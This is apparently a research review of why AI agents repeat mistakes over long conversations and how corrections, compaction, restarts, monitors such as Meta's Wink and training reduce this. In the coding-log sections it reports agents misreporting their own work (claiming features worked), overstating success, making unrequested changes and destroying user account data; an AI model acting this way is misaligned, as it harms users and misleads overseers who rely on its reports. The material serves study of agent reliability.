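Across the 15 models, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. A model would show about this change if its score fell from 90 to 76 in its best runs, which lowers aptitude by 16%, and from 70 to 34 in its worst, which raises unreliability from 20 points to 42. The models could often still do the task, but they became much less consistent.

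An overseer who sees the scheduling agent do well in one long session may wrongly expect it to do well in the next. Even at temperature 0, which is meant to make output predictable, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had gaps of about 30 points or more between their good and bad runs.

In a smaller experiment, Laban and colleagues divided 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and found that the loss did not grow steadily with the number of messages. Both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable when an instruction was split across just two messages, and splitting it further made little difference.

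#### Repeating what the user said

Repeating all the details at the end of the conversation should solve the problem if distance were the only cause. Laban and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on four tasks, and also tried repeating every earlier detail in each new message.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
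| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, all repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| All earlier pieces repeated in every message | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Repeating the full instruction in the last message recovered about half the loss, though some of this gain may have come from having another attempt. The remaining loss can't be due to distance from the instruction, so something in the earlier turns was still interfering.

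The model's own answers are a likely cause. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer before they had enough information, filling in the missing details with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on those answers. Models also gave more weight to the first and last messages than to those in the middle, so a correction's position in the conversation may matter as well as how far back it was made.

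The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. Their replies were 33% longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. Here too, reasoning did not prevent a model's earlier output from harming its later replies.

#### The dispute over intent

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the main problem is misunderstanding. Different people leave out different things, and a model fills the gaps with what an average user would want. The simulated user in this test never objects to a wrong guess, so the model may take the next message as approval.

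A second model, called a mediator, reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, which the main model then answers. The table shows average scores on four of the original tasks.

| Model | Complete instruction | In pieces | In pieces, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

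(The paper prints 92.7 for GPT-5.2 with a complete instruction, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

The mediator clearly helped, but the result doesn't show why. The rewritten request states the user's intent more clearly, and it also replaces a conversation full of the model's own premature answers. One rule the mediator learned from examples was to use only what the user had said and ignore the assistant's replies. Its success is therefore also consistent with Laban and colleagues' explanation.

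Liu and colleagues have better evidence that forgetting is not the main cause. A memory system that retrieved facts from earlier in the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 56.5.

They also argue that better training alone cannot close the gap, because the model lacks information it needs to interpret the user. That may be true early in a conversation, but in this test the user has supplied every detail by the end. *Found in Conversation* (2026) gives evidence against the claim. Models that trained themselves on mathematics conversations recovered 75% to 100% of the performance they had lost when instructions came in pieces, although the smallest model got worse when given complete instructions.

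Neither side tested an explicit correction. The simulated user adds details but never tells the model that its earlier answer was wrong. Saying so would have resolved some of the ambiguity that Liu and colleagues describe. A user who objected to the three-hour answer might get the right one much sooner.

#### Newer models

Reruns suggest the problem is shrinking slowly. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on newer models and found a 33% drop in accuracy, compared with 39% for earlier models. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. Laban suspects real users cause larger losses because they sometimes change their minds.

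*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) also found losses in all five models it tested. The losses were relatively large for database queries and tool calls, and varied more by model for code and mathematics. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) extends the finding to questions that require several facts. Letting the models search for documents improved their answers but did not remove the loss.

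*ToolTurns* (2026) tested agents on conversations with an opening request and two follow-ups. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on the opening request and 68.6% on the second follow-up. In every model, most of the loss came at the first follow-up, and Opus 4.8 regained 3.2 points at the second. The experiment with two to eight pieces also showed an early drop. Some of the loss in *ToolTurns* may be an artefact of scoring, because the model that graded the answers was not given tool results from earlier requests and might have marked down answers that correctly reused them.

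Two follow-ups are also too few to show what happens after two hundred steps. Newer models now outperform GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.8, so the loss could be larger or smaller in the strongest current models.

### Instructions lost in compaction

Compaction shortens the context, so it could reverse some effects of a long conversation. It can remove old mistakes and bring the remaining instructions closer to the next step, but it can also remove the instruction the agent needs.

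*MIRAGE* (2026) tested how well personal agents used evidence from earlier in a conversation at three points: early on, deep into the conversation but before compaction, and after compaction. GPT-5 succeeded at all three points in 76 of 100 cases. After compaction, the score of Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, recovered by 0.33, while that of Claude 4.5 Haiku fell by a further 0.05. Failures therefore do not consistently get worse with length from before compaction to after it.

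A summary's content matters more than its length. When Liu and colleagues tried a plain summary in place of their mediator, GPT-4o-mini's average score rose only from 53.6 to 54.7. That average combines a gain in coding, from 51.4 to 57.1, with a loss on database queries, from 52.5 to 44.9.

These results concern facts and task details. A correction may be easier to lose, because a summary of what the user wants can leave out what the user told the agent to stop doing.

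### What is known about each kind of length

The evidence is strongest for past errors. When Sinha and colleagues increased only the share of wrong answers in the history, accuracy fell, even in models that handled an equally long correct history well. This finding applies to a simple task and to models that answer without reasoning. Repeating one error also has a clear effect in small models and a variable effect in larger ones, but mostly in conversations where nobody objected to the error.

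Token count alone is a weaker explanation for the failure. Large models handled a hundred short turns almost perfectly when the history was correct, though this doesn't show how they would do in very long contexts. Splitting an instruction across several messages lowers performance substantially, but most of the drop appears by the second message, and there is little sign that it grows steadily after that. Compaction can help or hurt, depending on the model and on what the summary preserves.

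The effect of distance on an explicit correction is still unknown. To measure it, researchers could tell the scheduling agent once to put the year first, then have it complete 0, 50 or 200 unrelated steps before it needs another date. They would have to vary the number of failed date calls separately, and pad the shorter histories with neutral text so that every context had the same number of tokens. They could also repeat the correction just before the next date in one version and remove it in another, as a poor summary would.

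The test would measure uptake, the share of runs in which the agent uses the new format. If uptake fell with distance but recovered when the correction was repeated, a timely reminder would be enough. If it fell mainly with the number of failed calls, removing those calls from the conversation history would help more than a reminder. Researchers would need to run the test on current reasoning models, since the Qwen3 results show that reasoning can remove an effect that increasing model size does not.

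## What happens when people correct agents at work

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the mistake, the correction or both. At work, users have to notice a mistake themselves and decide what to say about it. Two large collections of coding sessions show what users said, but less about what the agents did next.

### How often users push back

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from developers who had installed a tool that saves their conversations with coding agents in public code repositories. The first release, in April 2026, covered 205 repositories. By September, the collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, with more than 229,000 user prompts. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

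A small language model read each prompt along with the conversation before it, and chose one of four labels:

| Label | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Supplies missing information or a new direction | "you changed the wrong file" |
| Rejection | Refuses or reverses the work without saying what would be right | "undo that" |
| Failure report | Reports that the result does not work | "it's still crashing" |
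| No pushback | Continues with the work | "now add a login page" |

In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in about 46% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. Both rates stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026.

The 46% is a rough figure. On 100 prompts that people had also labelled, the model's labels matched theirs 79 times on whether the prompt was pushback and 67 times on the exact label. The definition of "correction" is also broad. It includes changes of mind such as "on second thought, skip the tests", which don't show that the agent made a mistake.

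Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a stricter definition. They counted only episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer objected. GPT-5.4 searched for such episodes in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Of these sessions, 5,785 came from SWE-chat, so the two studies are not independent. A second pass discarded nearly half of the episodes. In about 39% of the discarded ones, GPT-5.4 had flagged behaviour that the developer never complained about. Human reviewers checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% of that sample genuine.

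By this definition, command-line agents had about 0.05 episodes per user turn, and agents built into code editors had about 0.13. One episode can involve several complaints, which explains part of the difference from 46%. But much of the pushback in SWE-chat is probably ordinary steering.

The most common complaint, in 38% of episodes, was that the agent had broken an explicit instruction. In 27% it had misread what the developer wanted, and in 23% it had misreported its own work, for example by saying that a feature worked when it did not. Some episodes had more than one of these problems.

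### Whether the same problem came back

Neither study reports how often the same complaint recurs within a session, but Tang and colleagues compared consecutive sessions in the same repository. After a session with at least one episode, the next session also had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without any.

The same type of problem also tended to recur. Among pairs of sessions that both had episodes, malformed commands and tool calls were 4.1 times as common after a session that contained them as they were overall, and faulty code was 1.6 times as common.

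A new session usually starts with an empty conversation, so an old mistake in the context probably doesn't explain this pattern. One of the printed cases suggests another explanation. An agent joined two commands with `&&`, which the developer's version of PowerShell did not accept. After the developer posted the error, the agent ran the commands separately. That correction worked, but another session on the same computer could easily start with the same mistake. Some repositories may also be harder to work on.

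Problems did return within some individual sessions. In one, a developer wanted to let people log in without a password. The agent's changes made the system delete and recreate its store of user accounts, which destroyed existing data. The developer complained angrily, but the agent's next changes would have deleted the accounts again. Other agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had repeatedly told them not to. Baumann and colleagues describe an agent that kept adjusting the wrong animation setting despite the user's corrections.

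### How the episodes ended

Tang and colleagues found a clear sign that the problem had been solved in only 1,504 episodes, or 9.3% of the total. In 91% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. The agent fixed it without pushback in 3%, and the developer took over in the rest. The 91% figure is not the success rate of corrections, because it leaves out episodes with no visible resolution. Corrections visibly worked in about 8.5% of all episodes, and the outcome of most others is unknown.

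The true success rate could be much higher, because a developer who gets what they wanted may move on without saying so. The share of unprompted fixes is small partly because the study normally counted an episode only if the developer had objected.

Frequent pushback can occur in sessions that go well overall. A language model gave 87.5% of SWE-chat sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100. Models that perform better also seem to need fewer corrections. *SWE-Together* (2026) found this using a simulated user on 109 tasks built from real sessions.

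### Automatic nudges at Meta

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that corrects coding agents without involving the user. A second model checks the agent's record at regular intervals while the agent keeps working. If it detects a problem, the harness adds a note, hidden from the user, to the agent's context. For example, an agent that keeps rereading an unchanged file receives a note to use the contents it already has.

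To find out how common such problems were, Nanda and colleagues had a language model classify about 42,800 agent runs from five weeks of normal use. Some runs had more than one problem.

| Problem | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 16.0% |
| Repeated tool call failures | 14.0% |
| Made changes nobody requested | 6.6% |
| Got stuck in a loop | 5.2% |
| Any of these | 29.2% |

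Claude Opus 4.5 failed to follow instructions in 13.2% of runs, compared with 18.7% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it got stuck in loops more often (3.6% of runs compared with 2.2%).

The researchers then examined 10,554 runs in which Wink had sent at least one note. Another language model read each run up to the note, the note itself and the next 15 steps. It counted the agent as recovered if the problem had stopped and the agent was making clear progress. By this measure, agents recovered in 90.9% of the runs with one note and 79.1% of those with several. People checked some of its decisions and found that about 86% of the recoveries it had counted were correct.

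The 90.9% overstates how often a single note is enough. An agent that ignored the first note was likely to receive another, which moved its run into the other group. Only 4,723 of the 10,554 runs, or 45%, received only one note and recovered. For reasoning problems, which in this study meant loops, the figure was 27%. The first note must have worked more often than that, because some later notes were about a different problem. Fifteen steps is also a short window, and a problem could return after it.

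Some agents would have recovered without help, so randomized comparisons are better evidence of Wink's effect than its 90.9% recovery rate. When Wink only monitored agents, it found a problem in 18.6% of its checks, compared with 15.1% when it also sent notes. In a separate 15-day trial, the notes reduced engineer interventions per session by 4.2%, an average that includes many sessions that never needed a note. Wink therefore seems to help, but by much less than the recovery rate implies.

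Agents most often failed to recover because they ignored the note, but this accounted for only 37% of the failures the researchers examined. In others, the agent stopped too early, a tool broke, or the agent could not resolve conflicting versions of the code.

### Telling an agent to switch strategy midway

Wink's notes varied from case to case, so its results cannot show which kind of correction works best. In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds by giving each to the same agent at the same point in its work.

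The agent had ten hours to train a small language model to do better on a test. It could use reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. Agents rarely changed strategy. Across 1,338 earlier runs by several agents, only 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training attempts (2.1%) differed in training method, data source or training stages.

For the experiment, Lim and colleagues took three completed runs by Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. One run used GSM8K (school mathematics), one used HumanEval (short programming problems) and one used AIME 2025 (competition mathematics). In all three, the agent had settled on supervised fine-tuning.

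The researchers went back to a point partway through each run and started two new branches. In one, they told the agent to switch to a named strategy that used reinforcement learning. In the other, they asked it to reconsider its strategy without naming an alternative. They compared the six resulting branches with what the agent had originally done in the same remaining time.

| Test | Original run | Asked to reconsider | Told to switch to a named strategy |
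|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.8% | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| HumanEval | 52.0% | 31.7% | 62.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

(The 48.0% comes from 150 GSM8K problems and the other two GSM8K scores from the full test.)

All three agents that were asked to reconsider kept supervised fine-tuning and spent their time adjusting the data and settings. All three that were told to switch did so, and the largest gain was 17.44 percentage points.

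The agent was able to use reinforcement learning, since it did so when told to, but it kept its original plan when it was only reminded to think again. In the original run, its first attempt at supervised fine-tuning solved no AIME 2025 problems. It tried supervised fine-tuning four more times, and every attempt also scored zero. This looks like stuck-in-set perseveration, since the evidence against the plan was strong and another strategy was available.

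An agent may keep its strategy even when it is given a specific alternative. In related runs, a second agent reviewed the results and made suggestions. The main agent adopted all 22 suggestions about details and none of the 21 about changing strategy. On HumanEval, the reviewer recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of 14 reviews. The main agent wrote the reinforcement learning code but never ran it. The successful instruction was a command to switch, whereas the reviewer only advised switching. Lim and colleagues did not test this difference separately, so the timing or source of the message could also have mattered.

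In one set of AIME runs, a correction before training changed the agent's plan but did not make the agent more flexible. A human reviewer persuaded it to put most of its effort into reinforcement learning. The agent then kept to that strategy as its scores fell, and it repeated attempts that its notes already listed as failures.

The experiment provides better evidence about the agent's choices than about the value of switching. The researchers picked the branch points and the alternative strategies after seeing how the runs ended, and they made only one fork of each kind per test. The original runs also seem to have been unusually poor. Three other runs on each test, with the same setup and no human guidance, averaged 77.3% on GSM8K and 62.8% on HumanEval. The instruction to switch may therefore have improved two weak runs without raising them above what the agent often achieved alone. Claude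 Opus 4.6 is also no longer current, and newer models may respond differently.

### What session logs cannot show

Session logs do not show how the same session would have gone without a correction. Users tend to correct an agent when the work is difficult or already going badly, so if corrected sessions end worse than others, the difficulty of the task may be the reason.

Logs also miss many of the worst sessions. SWE-chat receives a session only if the developer commits some code, so it may have no record of a developer who gives up and discards everything. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average success rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6 out of 100 if 20% of all sessions had ended this way and scored zero. Developers who quietly fix a mistake themselves also leave no complaint in the log.

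Users can't object to a problem they haven't noticed, and they may not notice one if they believe an agent that overstates its success. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked for such overstatements in 8,600 real sessions, including some from SWE-chat. Baumann and colleagues report that it found them in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions.

Some users are wrong, and the labels record that a user objected but not whether the objection was correct. An agent that rightly kept its answer after a mistaken correction could look as if it had ignored good advice.

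Researchers cannot solve these problems by replaying a log with a different agent. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) point out in *SWE-WhatIf* that each recorded message responds to what the first agent did. A complaint about committing code too early, for example, does not apply to an agent that waited. Kim and colleagues instead built a simulated user from each session. The simulated users' replies scored 53 out of 100 for similarity to what the real users wrote, higher than the other simulators they tested but still a rough match.

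### How much of the friction is perseveration

A user's pushback is evidence of perseveration only if the agent already had evidence against its response, could have done something else, and repeated the response anyway. Most of the pushback in logs probably doesn't meet these conditions. A user's first complaint is usually about a mistake the agent made before anyone corrected it, and pushback from a user who has changed their mind doesn't show that the agent made a mistake.

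The agent that nearly deleted the user accounts a second time meets all three conditions. The developer had reported the data loss, and the agent could have left that part of the system alone. The agent that used `&&` in PowerShell does not meet all three, because it changed its commands after seeing the error.

Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of 27% of their episodes. They attributed another 4% to lost context, as when an agent returned to a design the developer had already replaced. Compaction may have removed the developer's instruction in some of these cases.

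Wink's figures give a rough estimate of how often agents repeat errors during a run. Its definitions of loops and tool call failures both involve repetition, and together they affected at most 19% of runs. Probably only some of these runs show perseveration, because some agents may have been making different mistakes each time. But the 19% leaves out agents that ignored a user's feedback, which Wink counted as not following instructions.

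Perseveration is probably more common in runs that fail. *Failure as a Process* (2026) studied command-line coding agents. Before recovery became impossible, agents had responded to at least one sign of an error in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. In some failed runs, the agent kept repeating the same unsuccessful strategy, while in others it kept trying to fix the wrong problem.

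There is still no good estimate of how often agents act on corrections from people. Researchers could get one by checking the agent's next steps after each complaint, but they would also have to check that the complaint was correct and still in the agent's context. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* uses a similar method for coding agents that are stuck on a failing strategy. A language model reads the steps around a marked point and classifies whether the agent kept the strategy, abandoned it, or left too little evidence to tell.

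## Editing the history, restarting and retraining

Most of the corrections described so far add a message to the context and leave the earlier text unchanged. A developer can also edit that text, start again without it (a clean restart), or retrain the model to be less influenced by it. Researchers disagree about whether a clean restart is a good remedy.

### The case for a clean restart

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, recommends always clearing the context before a retry. The argument uses a model of an agent that has to complete $T$ tool calls in a row. On the first attempt, each call fails with probability $\varepsilon_0$. If the attempt fails and its record stays in the context, the error rate per call rises to $\varepsilon_1$. An attempt succeeds only if every call does, so the chances of success before and after a failure are

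$$p_0 = (1-\varepsilon_0)^T \qquad p_1 = (1-\varepsilon_1)^T$$

The chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is then

$$P_{\text{keep}} = 1-(1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1} \qquad P_{\text{clear}} = 1-(1-p_0)^K$$

In this model, clearing the context is better whenever $\varepsilon_1$ exceeds $\varepsilon_0$. Yang calls $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_0$ the cascade ratio, which measures how much harm the old attempt does.

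Yang estimates the cascade ratio from one coding agent's results on 500 real software issues. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* gives the agent's success rate as 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three attempts. If the attempts were independent, three would have solved 98.6% of the issues. If contamination explains the whole shortfall, the chance of success drops from 76.1% to 11.3% after a failure. Assuming eight calls per attempt, the error rate per call rises from 3.4% to 23.9%, a cascade ratio of 7.1.

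The fit is almost exact, but only because Yang adjusted one number to match one result. Differences in difficulty between issues could produce the same scores without contamination. An agent that could never solve 18.8% of the issues and solved each of the others 93.7% of the time would also score 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three.

In Yang's data, two other agents that did start afresh each time fell even further short of what independent attempts would have achieved. One solved 49.5% of issues within five attempts, compared with 86.7% under independence, and the other solved 44.1%, compared with 79.0%. Yang attributes these gaps to task difficulty, which could equally explain the gap for Verdent. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) also found that coding failures cluster on particular tasks. When two models both failed somewhere in the same series of requests, their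 first failures fell on the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with 5.4% if the positions had been independent.

It is also unclear whether Verdent's failed attempts stayed in the context, because the company describes the three attempts only as "consecutive". The ratio of 7.1 is therefore weak evidence of contamination. Cheng and colleagues provide better evidence, because they gave models the same problems with and without a wrong draft.

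### How sampling changes the picture

Yang's account conflicts with Gumaan's results because it treats each fresh attempt as a new random sample. Gumaan's small agent used greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling, so it repeated itself most after clean restarts.

Suppose the scheduling agent gives the wrong date format a probability of 60% and the right one 40%. Greedy decoding picks the wrong format after every restart. If the agent samples its output instead, the chance that three restarts all fail is $0.6^3$, or about 22%. But if the wrong format has a probability of 98%, three restarts all fail 94% of the time.

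Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is, can help. At temperature $\tau$, the software raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 2 would turn 98% and 2% into 87.5% and 12.5%, so three restarts would all fail 67% of the time. A higher temperature also makes other unlikely outputs, including new mistakes, more likely.

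Gumaan concludes that the context after a failure should differ from the context before it, but not by including the failed call. Two ways to do this are to describe the failure without quoting the call, or to restart with the required date format added to the instructions. The restart resembles errorless learning.

Noise can also add variation. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) tested an agent on a mechanical puzzle. According to Gumaan, making the agent's observations less accurate multiplied its success rate by up to 2.85, with fewer action loops. Conditions with more loops had lower success rates (correlation of −0.69), though this doesn't show that the loops caused the failures.

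Deleting part of the record can cause repetition, even with sampling. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) took 300 histories from an agent using Qwen3-8B. For each history, they sampled the next action eight times with the most recent completed call and its result included, and eight times with both removed. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the record was included and 48.8% when it was removed. An agent that can't see a result has good reason to ask for it again, so this isn't perseveration, but it shows that a record can prevent repetition as well as cause it.

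### When the record and the world disagree

A restart clears the context but does not undo what the agent has done. This does not matter if the scheduling agent's failed call only tried to list events. But if the agent has put a meeting on the wrong day, the meeting stays in the calendar after the record of it is deleted from the context.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what happens when an agent's record no longer matches the world. They stopped each agent partway through a task and saved its record and the exact state of the software it was using. They could then restore both repeatedly, change either one, and let a model continue from there.

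In the first experiment, the agent had to fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues, by looking up the right value for each slot. The researchers took 319 frozen states in which the agent had entered a wrong value, left that value in the grid, and changed only the record. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from each version for up to 24 steps. Recovery is the share of the next few unfinished or wrong slots, usually three, that held the right value at the end.

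| Record given to the model | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Unedited, with the wrong entry visible | 50.1% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| Unedited, plus a truthful note giving the mistake and the correct value | 65.8% |
| Edited to show that the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The truthful note raised recovery by 15.2 percentage points over the empty note. The edited record contained the same correct value but lowered recovery by 6.4 points compared with no edit.

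Most of the note's benefit, 11.6 points, came from the slot it named. In a further test, a note with only the correct value raised recovery by 11.7 points over the unedited record, compared with 16.5 for the full note. A note that identified the mistake without giving a replacement had no clear effect. This limits how widely the remedy can be used, because software that manages an agent's history often won't have the correct value.

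The mismatch also occurs without any editing. In 393 of the 1,074 original tasks that agents declared finished, the grid held a wrong value that the record showed as successfully entered.

#### A false report of success or failure

The second experiment also changed the state of the environment, using AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps with a shared database. The researchers froze each task just after the agent had successfully changed the database, for example by sending an email. They then restored the database to its state before or after the change, and set the tool's message to report either success or failure. The same two models continued from each of the four combinations on 65 tasks, with two runs each. The table shows how often they completed the whole task.

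| State of the database | Message reports success | Message reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing | 28.5% | 45.4% |
| Change made | 48.8% | 38.5% |

A success message lowered task success by 16.9 points when the change was missing from the database and raised it by 10.4 points when the change was there. The researchers repeated the test with six more models. In seven of the eight models, the message's effect depended on the database in the same direction, while GPT-4o-mini showed no clear effect.

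A false report of failure can make an agent repeat an action it has already completed. In tasks where the original step had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message. The models did not simply trust the message, since they still made the missing request again in 53% of runs when it falsely reported success.

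The two messages also differed in content, which could explain some of the effect. The failure message said that no data had changed, while the success message was whatever the app normally returned.

#### Why copying does not explain the results

Recovery fell with the edited version, even though it contained the correct value inside one of the agent's own calls, where the unedited version contained the wrong one. If the models had mainly copied values from the record, the edit should have helped. Copying does not explain the AppWorld reversal either, because the same success message helped with one database and hurt with the other.

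The models may instead have used the record as a list of what remained to be done, and skipped slots it showed as finished. This would explain the loss at the edited slot, but that slot accounted for only 2.3 of the 6.4 points. Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for the loss at the other slots. The note may also have worked partly because it came as a message from the user. The researchers did not test a false note from the user or a truthful edit to the agent's own call.

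These results show that in GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, what the record implies about the world can matter more than which strings it contains. They do not contradict Gumaan's evidence for copying, which came from far smaller models and measured the chance of repeating a particular failed call.

### Clearing and summarising the history

Harnesses often have to shorten a long history anyway. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried deleting all but the latest turn whenever the history reached 12 turns. They sampled at a temperature of 0.8, partly to avoid the loops that greedy decoding can cause. The table gives average scores across eight environments, including mazes, web shopping and household tasks.

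| Model | Full history | Last six turns | Cleared periodically | Cleared, with a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

Every model did better with its history cleared than with all of it kept. Adding a summary did not help further on average, so most of the benefit seems to come from removing old text. Wan and colleagues also found that Qwen3-8B paid less attention to the corresponding parts of its earlier replies, which is consistent with imitating them less.

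*DeLoop* found the opposite with the same Qwen3-8B model. Its main test was CodeGym, a set of tasks that take long sequences of tool calls. Replacing older history with a summary once it passed 4,096 tokens lowered task success from 31.7% to 25.1%. The share of runs with a loop rose from 29.0% to 57.3%. (A loop here means repeating an earlier call and getting the same result.)

The difference probably comes from the tasks. An agent on CodeGym often needs the results of earlier calls, while the latest observation may be enough for many steps in a game. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that clearing can cause failures when a task depends on early information.

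On CodeGym, 52% to 63% of runs contained a loop even when the summary explicitly listed past actions. In a quarter of the runs with ordinary summaries, the agent repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context. Those cases are closer to perseveration, because the agent asked again for a result it already had.

Summaries did help in *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models had to find the highest point of a hidden function by testing up to 48 positions. They often found a low peak early and spent the rest of their tests around it. Adding six summaries along the way raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.33 to 0.62, out of a possible 1. But the summaries also included gaps the model had not explored and a question about whether it might be stuck, so the improvement did not come from shortening alone.

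### Several short attempts instead of one long one

JafariRaviz and colleagues also divided the same 48 tests among up to four separate runs and kept the best result. This is like a series of clean restarts with a way to choose among them.

Splitting the work this way usually helped, although in theory it can't beat an ideal single run, which could test all the same positions. With four runs, GPT-5's score on a search through a branching tree rose from 0.63 to 0.94. Its score rose slightly on the hidden function, from 0.72 to 0.75, and fell slightly on a logic puzzle, from 0.78 to 0.76.

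Splitting helps when a longer run adds little to the chance of success. If $q(x)$ is the chance of success with budget $x$, then $m$ separate runs are better when

$$1-\bigl(1-q(x/m)\bigr)^m > q(x)$$

Suppose a run succeeds 40% of the time with the full budget and 20% of the time with a quarter of it. Four short runs then have a 59% chance of at least one success ($1-0.8^4$). The calculation assumes independent runs, so greedy decoding would remove the benefit.

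This remedy also needs a reliable way to identify the best result, such as the score these tasks provided. The runs must not interfere with each other either. Four agents could safely search the same document, but if they all sent the same email, the recipient would get four copies.

### Finding the faulty turn

A restart throws away useful information along with the mistake. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) tried to remove only the mistake.

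The Loci method is for conversations in which an assistant gradually narrows down what a user wants. Suppose a user asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records the opposite. Every flight it proposes will be wrong, but when the user rejects one, the assistant can't identify which of its earlier interpretations caused the problem.

Loci considers every option the user might want and asks which interpretations would have ruled it out. The suspicion score for interpretation $i$ is

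$$c_i = \sum_x b(x)\,[1-\ell_i(x)]$$

where $b(x)$ is the estimated probability that the user wants option $x$, and $\ell_i(x)$ is 1 if the interpretation allows that option and 0 if it rules it out. Suppose exactly one interpretation is wrong. Three flights would fit if the assistant dropped the departure time, and one would fit if it dropped the airline. If all four flights are equally likely, the departure time is the faulty interpretation with a probability of 3/4.

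The software removes an interpretation with a high score, asks the user about one with a middling score, and otherwise continues. In guessing games played by Llama-3.1-8B, the software needed an average of 8.1 further exchanges after a first failure, compared with 41.8 for restarting and about 20 for checking interpretations in a simpler order. Llama was also worse than Loci at finding its own mistakes, perhaps because whatever caused a misreading also affected the diagnosis.

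The advantage was smaller in conversations about bookings, such as hotel reservations, because asking for a few details again adds few exchanges. Loci needed 2.6 further exchanges, while restarting, the best alternative in that test, needed 3.2. Loci also requires a complete list of what the user might want and assumes that the user doesn't change their mind.

### Detecting loops and raising the temperature

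Some harnesses watch for repeated actions and intervene. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one that first warns the agent, then pauses and asks the user whether to allow the call if the agent repeats it. *CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer screen, uses simple rules to flag a possible loop, but intervenes only if the model confirms that the next action would make no progress. This could prevent false alarms over harmless repetition, such as scrolling, but the results with Loci suggest caution about relying on a model to diagnose itself.

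Intervention may be possible before the repetition starts. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues measured action entropy, which is low when a model is nearly certain what to do next. Entropy began to fall tens to hundreds of turns before a loop. Their detector compares recent values with those from runs without loops and raises an alarm when they differ significantly. *TIDE* (2026) also found low entropy during loops and attributes most loops to overconfidence.

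After an alarm, the harness can raise the temperature or summarise the history. Raising the temperature reduced the share of runs with loops from 26.7% to 22.9% for Klear-8B-SFT and from 13.7% to 8.2% for Qwen3-Coder-30B. Summarising reduced the shares to 24.5% and 9.6%, so most of the loops remained with either method. Summaries prevented slightly fewer loops but better preserved the accuracy of strong models.

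### Training an agent on its own loops

A harness can block a repeated call without changing the model's tendency to make it. In *DeLoop*, Qwen3-8B tried to repeat a call in 71.3% of tasks when software refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result, compared with 69.8% without the block.

Chen, Singh and colleagues therefore trained the model on its own loops. In one run, an agent searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same answer each time, because it had not marked that server as visited. Eventually it marked the server, which broke the loop. The researchers paired each repeated search with the later action that broke the loop, and trained the model to prefer the later action. The method needs no correct answers and can use runs that failed overall, but it can't use loops that the agent never escapes.

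After training on 8,000 such pairs, Qwen3-8B looped in 6.1% of runs instead of 57.3%. Its task success barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%, so looping was not the main reason it failed. It also took a third as many steps, which gave it fewer chances to loop. The larger Qwen3-32B's task success rose more, from 37.7% to 44.8%, and its loop rate fell from 38.5% to 12.9%.

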